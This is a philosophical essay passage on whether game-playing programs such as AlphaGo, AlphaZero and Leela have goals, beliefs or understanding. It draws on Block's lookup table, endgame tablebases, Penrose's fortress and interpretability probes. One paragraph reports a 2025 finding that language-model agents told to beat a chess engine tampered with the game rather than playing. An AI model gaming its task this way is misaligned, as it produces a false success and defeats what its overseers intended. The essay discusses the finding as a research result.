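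Noë is surely right that chess would not exist if nobody had cared about it, but it is less clear that every player has to care. *The Trouble with Losing at Chess*, an essay from the Peabody Essex Museum, says more cautiously that a machine is not playing "in any recognizable human sense". This leaves open what the machine is doing when it picks a winning move.

### One point or twenty

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from a number that recorded only who had won, so a win by half a point and a win by fifty both counted as +1. As a result, it tends to give away points when it is well ahead, which puzzled people who watched it.

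Suppose AlphaGo has to choose between two moves near the end of a game. Move A gives a 99 per cent chance of winning, usually by one point. Move B gives a 97 per cent chance, usually by twenty. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, A is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and B is worth 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. AlphaGo plays A, giving up nineteen points for a slightly safer win, because the margin isn't part of the calculation.

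KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, adds a smaller reward for score. This reward rises with the number of points but levels off, so a very large lead is worth little more than a large one. The score-reward figures in the table below are invented, and each is an average over the ways the game might end.

| | Chance of winning | Usual margin | Value from winning | Reward for score | Total |
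|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 99% | 1 point | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Move B | 97% | 20 points | 0.94 | 0.12 | 1.06 |

With these numbers KataGo plays B. Each percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02, so B's extra 0.10 for score offsets a winning chance five percentage points lower. If B won only 93 per cent of the time, its total would fall to 0.98 and KataGo would choose A.

AlphaGo plays slack moves when it is ahead because its training scored only whether it won or lost, not by how much. A human opponent might take these moves for carelessness or even contempt. This scoring also makes every defeat equally bad, so a program trained this way has no reason to lose by a little rather than a lot, whereas many people who are losing would like to do so respectably.

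These habits are also evidence against the idea that a program's play is compatible with any goal. The description "it wants to win and doesn't care by how much" predicts that AlphaGo will choose A, while "it wants as many points as possible" predicts B. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance could work out which description fits from enough games. Whether that description is literally true depends on what it refers to in the program.

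### Where the goal might be

DeepMind's staff wanted AlphaGo to beat the best human players, and they could have had that goal whatever the program was like inside. A carpenter likewise wants a chair to bear a person's weight, but it would be odd to conclude that the chair wants this too. Halpern and Boden both rely on this distinction between having a goal and being built to serve one when they trace whatever a computer does to what some person intended.

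The training signal is the result of each game of self-play, which is used to adjust the network's weights. Training on this signal doesn't simply pass the goal of winning on to the program, either. A reader commenting on *meh bots* compares this to evolution. People evolved to enjoy sex because it led to reproduction, but people who use contraception want sex without having children. In the same way, training on wins might produce a program that pursues something that usually accompanied winning. The signal is also absent when AlphaGo plays a match, since nobody knows the result until the game is over.

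AlphaZero's choice of move is guided by a value estimate, the network's prediction of how the game will end. This estimate looks more like a belief than a desire. If a programmer added a minus sign so that, on AlphaZero's own turns, the search preferred the moves with the lowest value, the same network would help it to lose. It would lose skilfully but not perfectly, because the network had learned from games in which both sides tried to win. What the network had learned about chess would not change. If anything in AlphaZero plays the part of wanting to win, it is the rule that makes the search favour high values.

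For Boden's side, the minus sign shows how shallow the "wanting" is, since nobody could make Kasparov long to lose without changing a great deal else about him. But philosophers often describe a desire as a state that leads someone to do whatever they believe will bring a certain thing about, and a desire is supposed to be able to change while beliefs stay the same. On that account, AlphaZero has something like a desire to win during a game. It differs from a stone rolling downhill, which another reader of *meh bots* offered as a simple case of something tending towards an end. A wall would stop the stone, whereas AlphaZero's search finds another way to win when an opponent blocks one of its plans.

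### Butlin: trained to have goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some trained programs do have goals and act to achieve them. In supervised learning, training corrects each of a system's outputs against the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the system's outputs affect what it encounters next, and training rewards it for the results of a whole series of outputs. Butlin thinks that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because a system learns to do things for the sake of their effects only through that kind of training.

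AlphaGo's policy network was trained in two stages. It first learned to predict experts' moves, and whether the expert went on to win or lose made no difference to how it was corrected. It then learned through self-play, where the training strengthened moves that led to wins. On Butlin's account, the network acquired a goal only in the second stage.

On Butlin's account, the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to copy Stockfish's ratings would not have the goal of winning, because it learned by supervised learning alone, although it plays fast games at grandmaster level. A network trained by self-play might choose the same move in every position, yet only that network would be trying to win. Someone who judges by behaviour will find this hard to accept. Butlin can answer that two things may look alike for different reasons. A stick insect has its shape because it fools birds,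 while a twig has a similar shape for other reasons.

Butlin's *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) adds that a system that uses a model of its surroundings to look ahead can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. AlphaZero looks ahead in this way. Its model is the rules of chess, and it chooses a move because of the positions the move would lead to. Butlin's argument does not require the system to feel anything, so he can agree with Boden that AlphaGo felt no exultation. They disagree about whether having a goal requires feelings or needs. Butlin's argument also does not count against Suits's view, since a system could act for the sake of winning without ever having accepted a rule.

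### A desire that works only at the board

Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg take a position between these two. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2021), they are willing to speak of a machine's desires but deny that AlphaZero could turn itself into a general agent, one that can act in many contexts. Carchidi cites them among the replies to AlphaGo Zero's developers, who wrote that their method could work "even in the most challenging of domains".

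Jebari and Lundborg base their argument on a difference between beliefs and desires. An agent can acquire new beliefs by learning about the world, but a new desire has to come from an existing desire or from outside the agent, such as from a programmer or natural selection. For example, someone who wants to be respected can come to want a chess title, and then a good teacher. Jebari and Lundborg call desires that can direct behaviour across many contexts "productive". AlphaZero's desire to win at chess isn't productive, because it only guides which piece to move. They argue that an agent with only unproductive desires can't derive productive ones from them, so people would have to build in general agency.

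One objection is that a system that wants to win at chess could come to want other things that would help it win, such as more processors or not being switched off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro reasons roughly this way about advanced AI systems, and Boden replied that Omohundro takes it for granted that they can care about such things. A simpler answer for AlphaZero is that its model of the world contains only chess positions, and no move on the board would get it another processor. Because this answer depends on what AlphaZero can represent and do, the objection might succeed against a system that pursued the same goal with more ways of acting.

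In 2025, researchers reported that some language models that could run commands on a computer, when told to beat a strong chess engine, tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. The only reason AlphaZero would never do this is that it can't. The language models' behaviour looks more like wanting something in the everyday sense, because they found another way to get it when the obvious one was too hard. It is less clear what their goal was. Their designers presumably did not want them to cheat, and their training rewarded success at many kinds of task, not at chess in particular.

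Suits would deny that the models that tampered were trying to win. He says that a golfer who lies about his score may take home the trophy but hasn't won, because nobody can win a game without playing it. The cheat has replaced the goal of winning with another, such as getting the money. By this standard, the models were pursuing a recorded win, which can be reached without playing. Haugeland would add that they did not hold the pieces to the rules.

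It may still be wrong to call these models cheats, because a cheat has joined the game and only pretends to keep its rules. A model that took its instructions to mean "produce a win by whatever means you have" may never have joined the game. When Smith complained about the rule against going through B, Jones told him that the officials must have thought he was in the race. Such a model would be in the same position as Smith.

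## Whether stored answers or brute-force search can amount to understanding

A machine that looks up every answer in a table is an obvious counterexample to McDermott's claim that the same results show the same intelligence. If such a machine would understand nothing however well it did, then good play is not enough to show that a program understands, and one also has to know how it produced its moves.

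### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined a version of Turing's test that lasts an hour. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time. A large team writes down all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and the machine stores them. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

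This machine could reply sensibly to anything, including remarks that nobody ever makes to it. Yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside, and that some ways of producing the behaviour rule intelligence out. An intelligent machine needn't work as people do, on his view, and he allows that Martians with very different minds could be intelligent.

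Block supports this with a story in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He copies each opponent's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. If one beats him, he beats the other, and he always scores one point out of two. Anyone who saw only the moves would think him a genius, but he is using a trick he read about in a comic book.

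The story also counters the objection that Block has merely given "intelligent" a new meaning, because people already take the word back when they find out how Jones did it. Block says that if people built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, not its makers'. His argument does not apply to AlphaZero, because its developers did not think of its moves.

### Tables for chess endings

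Chess has a real table of this kind, though only for positions with few pieces. The ending of king and queen against king has about 40,000 positions, not counting reflections and rotations. A computer lists them and marks every position in which Black is already checkmated. It then marks the positions from which White can move straight into one of these, and next those in which every legal move by Black leads to a position already marked. It repeats these two steps until it finds no new positions to mark. The positions left unmarked are draws.

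For example, White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, Black has a king on c8, and it is Black's move. Black's king can go only to b8 or d8, and the queen mates on the next move either way. The computer marks the position as lost for Black without any rule about driving kings to the edge of the board.

Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so the builders need the tables for those endings first. They also need the table for each ending that a pawn promotion could produce. According to Lichess' *Op1*, the ending of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn depends on 175 other eight-piece endings.

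Endgame tables for all positions with up to seven pieces have existed since 2018. The seven-piece set took five months to compute, according to Lichess' *7 piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. In 2025 Lichess added the eight-piece positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These are only 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach. One such ending arose in the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts needed about thirty years to show convincingly that a single bishop move would have saved Black, and a lookup in the table confirms this at once. Lichess does not expect the full eight-piece tables soon.

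The longest forced wins in the tables are far longer than most whole games. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) lists the records, counting either the moves to checkmate or the moves to the capture or promotion that turns the position into a simpler win.

| Pieces | Longest forced win found | Counted to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 115 moves | Checkmate |
| 6 | 262 moves | Checkmate |
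| 7 | 549 moves | Checkmate |
| 7 | 517 moves | Capture or promotion |
| 8 (without pawns) | 584 moves | Capture or promotion |

Many of these stored wins would not count in ordinary play, where either side can claim a draw after 50 moves each without a capture or a pawn move. They are still correct, and nobody can explain them. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the 262-move win and said that a grandmaster understands its moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

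This makes a tablebase different from Block's machine in one respect. Jones borrowed his moves from grandmasters, and the conversation machine's jokes come from its programmers, but nobody thought of the moves in the 262-move win. The tablebase's programmers understood chess only well enough to write the rules and the marking procedure. Someone who denies that the table understands the ending therefore has to say that perfect play in these endings needs no understanding, given enough storage, because there is nobody else to whom the understanding could belong.

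### What people learn from a perfect table

If the tables contained an understanding of chess, one might expect a good student to be able to learn it from them. The test case was the ending with two bishops against a knight. In 1851 the German players Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz described a defensive set-up that they thought let the knight draw. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built the table for this ending in 1983. It showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take them 66 moves to capture the knight.

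John Roycroft, a British expert on composed endgames, then tried to master the ending from the table. He could look up a perfect move for any position, but the table contained no explanation of what the move was for. After long study he worked out the broad stages of the win, but he never learned to play it reliably against perfect defence.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence who followed Roycroft's attempt closely, thought the problem was general. A program can play without error yet contain nothing a person can grasp, because it either stores or calculates too much. He called the range between these extremes the human window, where a method is small enough to remember and quick enough to carry out in one's head.

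A small program can also be too hard for people to understand. Michie (1982) describes ID3, a program that learned from examples to recognise patterns in the ending of king and rook against king and knight. Masters spot these patterns easily, but programmers had found them practically impossible to write down. ID3 produced decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests that end in a verdict. Michie complained elsewhere that the trees gave the right answers but chess experts could not understand them.

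All this shows that people can't learn much from such programs, but it doesn't settle whether the programs understand anything. Good players are often bad teachers. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) point out in *The Game Is Not over Yet* that strong Go players find it hard to put their knowledge into words and may say only that a move felt right. If a method must be explainable to count as understanding, much of what human experts do won't count either.

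### Why nobody can store the whole game

The computer scientist John Tromp has estimated the number of legal chess positions at about 4.8 × 10^44. The seven-piece tables cover 4.2 × 10^14 positions in 18.4 terabytes. That is about a third of a bit per position, because neighbouring positions often have the same result and the files compress well. At that rate, a table for all of chess would need about 2 × 10^43 bytes. The partial eight-piece tables fit on three hard drives holding about 23 terabytes each. A table for all of chess would take some 9 × 10^29 drives of that size, which together would weigh about a third as much as the Sun if each weighed 700 grams.

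Storing the result of every position would be much harder for Go. In 2016 Tromp published the exact number of legal positions on the full board, which is about 2.1 × 10^170. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store the results of some 10^90 positions.

A player could use a smaller table, because it needs a move only for positions that can arise when it follows that table. The usual rough guess is that the number of these positions is the square root of the total. That gives about 10^85 for Go, still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and about 2 × 10^22 for chess, some 50 million times as many as in the seven-piece tables. Even if engineers could one day store that many, they would still have to work out which moves to put in.

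Block had already considered this objection. He roughly estimated that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences with 10^15 possibilities for each, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. He replied that the machine only has to be conceivable. If intelligence were defined as the capacity to respond sensibly, a machine that had this capacity without being intelligent would refute the definition, even if it could never be built.

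That seems right about the definition, but it does little to weaken the view that good play is evidence of understanding. If a program on an ordinary computer plays well from the opening to the endgame, it can't be taking most of its moves from a stored list, so its success shows something about how it works.

### Is compression understanding?

The program's success shows that it has found some way to get good moves out of something much smaller than a full list. For example, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on Stockfish's ratings, using about 57 ratings for each of the network's weights, and it could solve puzzles it had not seen. This might be what understanding is, since a pupil who understands arithmetic doesn't need to remember every sum.

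A usable method has to be fast as well as small. A program containing the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line to the end would fit on a few pages and would play perfectly if it could finish the calculation, but no computer could. The table has the opposite problem, because it hardly calculates but needs too much storage. The American computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made a similar point when they described the task of intelligence as averting an exponential explosion of search.

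Block considers adding this to the definition, so that intelligence becomes the capacity to respond sensibly without such an explosion. He points out that doing so accepts his main conclusion, because the definition now depends on how the machine gets its answers. He also asks whether the definition should rule out the explosion entirely or only require that it happen too late to matter. The first version may exclude people, since human thinking may only delay the explosion, while the second might admit a smaller version of his table.

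His other example is a computer that works out the motion of every particle in your body, and so predicts what you would type. It needs no enormous table and could run for years on the same equations. Block thinks that when it seems to do philosophy, it is only calculating the paths of particles. A similar simulation of Kasparov would produce Kasparov's moves. But this example is much less persuasive than the table, because everything that happens in Kasparov's brain when he thinks about a position would have a counterpart in the simulation. McDermott would say that the brain also consists of parts that know nothing about chess.

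The tablebases give a simpler reason to doubt that compression is understanding. A newer file format helped to cut the seven-piece tables from 140 terabytes to 18.4, and nobody thinks the smaller files understand more. A table has no answer for a position whose entry is missing, whereas Ruoss's network usually gives a good answer even for positions it wasn't trained on. So the relevant kind of compression is one that also works for new cases. However, a network can make errors that a table can't. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used the tables to measure the errors of Leela Chess Zero in endings with only three or four pieces.

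Even a small, fast method that handles new positions may look nothing like judgement. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs assessed a position by finishing the game many times with random moves and counting how often each side won. If Black won 600 games out of 1,000, the program put Black's chances at 60 per cent. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen report that this method, combined with a tree search, played at the level of a strong amateur and could tell living groups from dead ones. They find it "rather silly" that a program can play well while spending most of its time on random moves, but they ask how different this is from a brain, since neurons seem to make use of noise.

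Someone who equates understanding with skill can accept that these programs understood a good deal of Go. Others will require something inside the program that corresponds to a group or an eye, and random games contain nothing like that except what an observer finds on the board. Compression that works on new positions is good evidence that a program isn't just looking up stored answers, but it doesn't show which view is right.

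### Fortresses

One weakness of brute-force search is that chess engines are often bad at recognising a fortress, a position in which the stronger side can never break through, however long the game lasts. People can often recognise one. The set-up that Kling and Horwitz recommended for the knight was supposed to be a fortress, and the table showed that it wasn't, but other fortresses are real.

The British physicist Roger Penrose has used chess positions to argue that no computer can reproduce human understanding. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he publicised a position that someone had given to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue. White's pawns formed a wall that kept out a much stronger black army, and White could avoid losing simply by moving the king about behind it. Deep Thought used one of the pawns to capture a rook, which opened the wall and lost the game.

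Roger Penrose devised a new chess position in 2017, when the Penrose Institute opened to study consciousness through physics. White has a king and four pawns against a king, queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) quotes the institute's co-founder James Tagg, who said that a person soon sees what White must and must not do, while a computer would need more calculations than supercomputers could then manage.

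Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind a tangle of pawns and can't move. Only the three bishops can, and they are all confined to dark squares. White's pawns stand on light squares, so the bishops can't capture them. The white king can keep stepping diagonally from one light square to the next, where no bishop can attack it. White draws by doing this for ever and declining to take a rook with a pawn. As in Dijkstra's proof about the dominoes, looking at the colours of the squares removes the need to try out the moves.

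The engines evaluated the position very differently. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* reports that an old engine, Fritz 13, put Black 31.72 pawns ahead. Houdini 5 searched 34 half-moves deep (a half-move is a move by one side) and put Black 24.91 pawns ahead. By the usual piece values (queen nine, rook five, bishop three, pawn one), Black's extra material is worth 29 pawns, so the engines seem to have done little more than count the pieces.

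The search couldn't correct this. Looking ahead helps when an advantage eventually leads to a concrete result, such as a capture or a mate. In Penrose's position nothing has changed after 34 half-moves, so the evaluation function still gives Black a huge lead. The 50-move rule, which ends a game after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, would take effect only after 100 half-moves.

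GE repeats the Penrose Institute's explanation that the three bishops force the computer into a search that soon exceeds all the computing power on Earth. The bishops and the king can move in an astronomical number of sequences, but these keep returning to the same positions. While White leaves the pawns alone, the bishops have 26 free dark squares and can be placed on them in 2,600 ways. The king then has at most 48 squares, and either side may be to move, so there are fewer than 250,000 positions. A program that recorded the positions it had visited could check all of them in about a second and prove the draw.

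So the position shows a fault in how people had written these engines, not a limit on what computers can do. The programmer H. G. Muller made this point in the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*. He thought that even an Arduino Uno, a cheap hobbyist's circuit board, could probably solve the problem with the right program, and added that people don't develop chess engines "to understand Chess". In ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess*, a message that accompanied another fortress, by the grandmaster Miguel Illescas, similarly suggested that programmers were either uninterested in such unlikely positions or lazy.

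Programmers had a practical reason to leave out a check for fortresses: engines tend to play fortresses correctly even when they evaluate them wrongly. Dann Corbit, another contributor to *Penrose Puzzle*, said that the three leading engines of the time all found White's drawing play immediately. Taking a rook loses quickly, and an ordinary search can detect that. The wrong evaluation matters mainly earlier in the game, when an engine with the stronger side may head for a fortress because it evaluates the position as winning. A third contributor thought this happened too rarely to justify the computing time a check would take.

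The published scores for Penrose's position come from old engines, and today's Stockfish is far stronger. It also reduces its score the longer a game goes without a capture or a pawn move, so its score for a fortress drifts towards a draw, but only after many aimless moves. Engines can also make the opposite mistake. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an ending that the tables show is won for Black. An engine without those tables rated Black only slightly better and was likely to shuffle its pieces for the next hundred moves.

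A person who sees why Penrose's position is a draw can also say what would change if one bishop moved on light squares, while an engine that counts 29 points of material would have to search again to find out. Someone who cares only about moves can still say that an engine that holds the draw understands the position well enough. But for these positions, the complaint that brute force is a poor substitute for understanding seems justified to me, though it applies to a particular kind of evaluation function.

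### What chess masters see

Experiments support the opposite idea, that masters play well because they see what matters. De Groot asked players to think aloud, and he also showed them an unfamiliar position for a few seconds and had them set it up again from memory. The strongest players replaced nearly every piece correctly, while ordinary club players got about half right.

William Chase and Newell's collaborator Herbert Simon repeated the test in 1973 with a master, a good club player and a beginner, who saw each position for five seconds. With middlegame positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others. Later studies with more players found that masters keep a small advantage with random positions, but the main result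 has held up.

So masters don't have unusually good memories in general. Chase and Simon thought masters remember a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, such as a castled king with its pawns. Researchers have estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of chunks, and recognizing one may bring a good move to mind.

This makes it harder to contrast human understanding with stored answers, since much of a master's skill consists of patterns stored over years of practice. Unlike a tablebase entry, which applies to only one position, a chunk is a fragment that can appear in many positions, including new ones. However, the experiments tested memory, not play, and players might remember positions well because they understand them.

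### Dreyfus and the master who added numbers

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and for decades the best-known critic of artificial intelligence, thought that beginners follow rules, such as the point values of chess pieces, but that experts no longer do. In his view, a player with enough experience looks at the board and sees what to do, usually without calculating or comparing alternatives. The computers he criticised could only follow rules, so he expected them to fall short of experts.

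Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, which summarises an essay by the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, says that in 1992 Dreyfus still thought formidable chess computers would always be science fiction. If he did, Deep Blue proved him wrong within five years, but he could still have been right about how people play chess.

He and his brother Stuart tried to show this in the 1980s with Julio Kaplan, an international master. Kaplan played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers that he heard about once a second. The adding was supposed to keep the analytical part of his mind busy. Kaplan more than held his own, and the Dreyfus brothers described his play as fluid and coordinated.

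The test had only one subject, whose opponent was already weaker, and five seconds leaves anyone little time to calculate. Adding numbers may also interfere with verbal thinking more than with visual thinking, so Kaplan might still have imagined a move or two ahead. The games suggest that a master can play decent chess with very little deliberate analysis, but they don't show that calculation adds nothing when there is time for it. De Groot's masters looked ahead when they had the chance, and a first glance at Penrose's position can mislead because Black has so much more material.

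Trained networks weaken the contrast Dreyfus drew between people and computers. Switching off AlphaGo Zero's search is a little like making Kaplan add numbers, because the program then has to play the first move its network suggests. Without search, AlphaGo Zero was much weaker but still played like a good professional, and Ruoss and colleagues' network plays well without ever searching. No programmer gave either network rules for choosing good moves. If seeing the right move without working it out is the mark of an expert, machines can meet that standard.

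A defender of Dreyfus could answer that a network does follow rules, since it turns a position into a move by multiplying and adding. But neurons also follow regular laws, and Dreyfus did not think this made a master a rule-follower. He made a better point in the 1990s, when he doubted that networks would generalise from their examples in ways people find sensible unless they shared human bodies and needs, which determine which similarities matter to us. That is plausible for telling a joke or crossing a busy street. In chess, however, the rules and the result determine which similarities matter, and a network can learn those similarities from games.

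A network and a master may still choose the same move based on quite different features of the position. Chase and Simon had to infer the master's chunks from his pauses as he put the pieces back, but researchers can record every number a network computes in choosing a move.

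## What has been found inside game-playing networks

AlphaZero's chess network processes each position through 20 layers of calculation, each of which produces 16,384 numbers called activations. Anyone with the program can print them out, but they do little on their own to explain a move, just as a record of every neuron in Kasparov's brain would do little to explain one of his. The network might play well just by matching positions to many surface patterns, with nothing inside it that corresponds to a threat, a plan or even a board. Researchers have been trying to find out whether this is so by working out what the activations represent and whether the network's choice of move depends on them.

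### How a probe works

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information out of a network's activations. To find out whether a layer keeps track of king safety, for example, they run the network on many positions and record the activations, along with a king-safety score from some other source. The probe estimates the score with a weighted sum:

estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

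The a's are activations. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the estimates are as close to the scores as possible. The researchers then test the probe on new positions.

A common measure of success, r², compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average, and a perfect probe gets 1. Suppose three positions have scores of +2, 0 and −2, and the probe estimates +1, 0 and −1. Its squared errors add up to 2. If it had guessed the average, 0, every time, they would add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

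The probe has to be simple, because a large neural network could compute from the raw board whether a queen was in danger, and its success would then reveal nothing about AlphaZero. The raw board already contains all the information about the position, so a layer can only put that information into a form that is easier to use, much as unscrambling the pixels of a photograph makes a face visible. Researchers therefore compare the probe with one trained on the raw board, or on a network with random weights.

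Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. The probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with king safety, such as the number of pieces left on the board. Or the network may contain the information, but the later layers may not use it. To test for use, researchers change the activations and see whether the network's choice of move changes as expected. But the change may produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal play, and the network may then choose badly simply because the change has disrupted its processing.

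### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained probes for a wide range of human chess concepts. They took some concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of an older version of Stockfish and wrote 116 more themselves, such as whether a piece is pinned. AlphaZero had learned only from games against itself, so it could not have copied these concepts from people.

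Many of the concepts became readable at about the same time, around 32,000 steps into a training run of a million. Stockfish's overall score for a position was hard to read before step 16,000, but by step 64,000 a probe on the tenth layer could predict it with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave similar results. The network's own estimate of who would win depended mainly on material at first, and king safety and piece mobility became important only later. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones early in its training.

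Probes also detect different information in different layers. Information about checks and possible captures of the queen builds up over the early layers. This is partly because each step of the calculation combines only neighbouring squares, so connecting a bishop with a queen at the far end of its diagonal takes several layers. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move keep improving throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the search program.

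Some information, such as threats and the balance of material, is easiest for probes to read in early layers and much harder to read in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information as intermediate results and then discards it, or stores it in a form that can't be read with a weighted sum. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, never became readable.

In each of the 12 positions where the probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such captures because its search plays out exchanges before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the coming capture into account.

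These results make it hard to argue that AlphaZero's network has nothing in common with a human player's view of the board. They don't show that AlphaZero chooses its moves because of king safety or threats, and McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure only correlation. Probes can also find only concepts that somebody has already thought of. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues later looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have, and asked four grandmasters to study them.

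### A board that nobody supplied

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the board position as input. A harder test is whether a network given only lists of moves will learn to represent a board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tried this with Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so working out the colours from a list of moves requires tracking the changes move by move.

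The researchers trained a small language model to predict the next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each square as an arbitrary word, with nothing to indicate that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a network on the rest. That network's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

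A probe could read the board from the network's activations, getting 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got 26 per cent wrong on a network with random weights. This probe was a little more complicated than a weighted sum, which had got at least 20 per cent wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then showed that a weighted sum works if it looks for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. So when a probe fails, the network may still represent the information in different terms.

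Li and colleagues then edited the board inside the network. For example, they might change the activations until the probe's output for a square switched from white to black. If the network used this internal board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc there. It did so almost perfectly. The researchers counted each legal move the network left out, and each illegal move it included, as a mistake. Judged by the altered board, the network made an average of 0.12 mistakes over 1,000 positions with the edit and 2.68 without it.

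The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 boards that could never arise in a legal game, and the average number of mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This largely removes the worry about damage, since a damaged network would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves for a board unlike any in its training.

When the researchers changed a disc in one layer, the next layer sometimes changed it back, presumably because it still had access to the record of moves, so they had to repeat the edit in the layers that followed. The network partly meets Cummins's conditions for belief, because it represents the disc, its predictions depend on that representation, and this correction looks like a very simple form of checking.

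Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, did a similar experiment with chess, using 16 million games that people had played on Lichess. His networks read each game as text, one character at a time, and learned to predict the next character. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against Stockfish's weakest setting. A probe identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of the squares, compared with 74.7 per cent when applied to a network with random weights.

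Karvonen deleted a pawn from this internal board by subtracting from the activations the pattern that his probe associated with a pawn on that square, leaving the text of the game unchanged. He did this in 5,000 positions, each time deleting a piece that the network was about to move. Without the edit, only 40.5 per cent of the network's moves were legal on a board missing that piece, and most of the illegal ones were attempts to move it. With the edit, 92 per cent were legal. The edit also blurred the positions of other pieces on the internal board, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

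When Karvonen deleted a pawn from the network's internal representation of the board, the network usually adjusted its other moves to fit the pawn's absence. Deleting an entry from a tablebase would change the answer for only one position. This is good evidence that these networks store more than surface patterns, and that they have something Block's table of conversations lacks, a representation that many different moves depend on. It also comes close to what Fodor demanded, since the belief that there is a pawn on c2 corresponds to something inside the player that one can find and remove.

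Researchers often call an internal board of this kind a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines the term as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produces the data. By this definition the Othello and chess networks have world models, though the paper notes that people still dispute how far other networks learn such models rather than only surface statistics. A world model in this sense needn't represent what will happen next, so having one doesn't show that a network can plan.

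### Looking ahead without a search program

Leela Chess Zero's policy network chooses a move in a single pass through its layers, without trying out any continuations on a board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network still uses information about later moves to choose the current one.

To find positions where looking ahead would matter, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since a player might solve those by rules of thumb. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, because they would not know which continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take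 it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

Leela's network suits this kind of study because it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and then on a slightly altered position, perhaps with one piece added or removed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but made little difference to the weaker network. Then they ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the winning move became much less likely, the replaced activations must have mattered.

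Unsurprisingly, the most important square in the early layers was the one they had altered, and in the last layers it was the square where White's first move lands. In the layers between, it was often the square where White's second move would land, such as h4 in the example. Replacing the activations for that square in the tenth layer typically had an effect equivalent to lowering the winning move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from these three squares, even the most influential square in each puzzle had an effect equivalent only to a drop from 50 to about 37 per cent.

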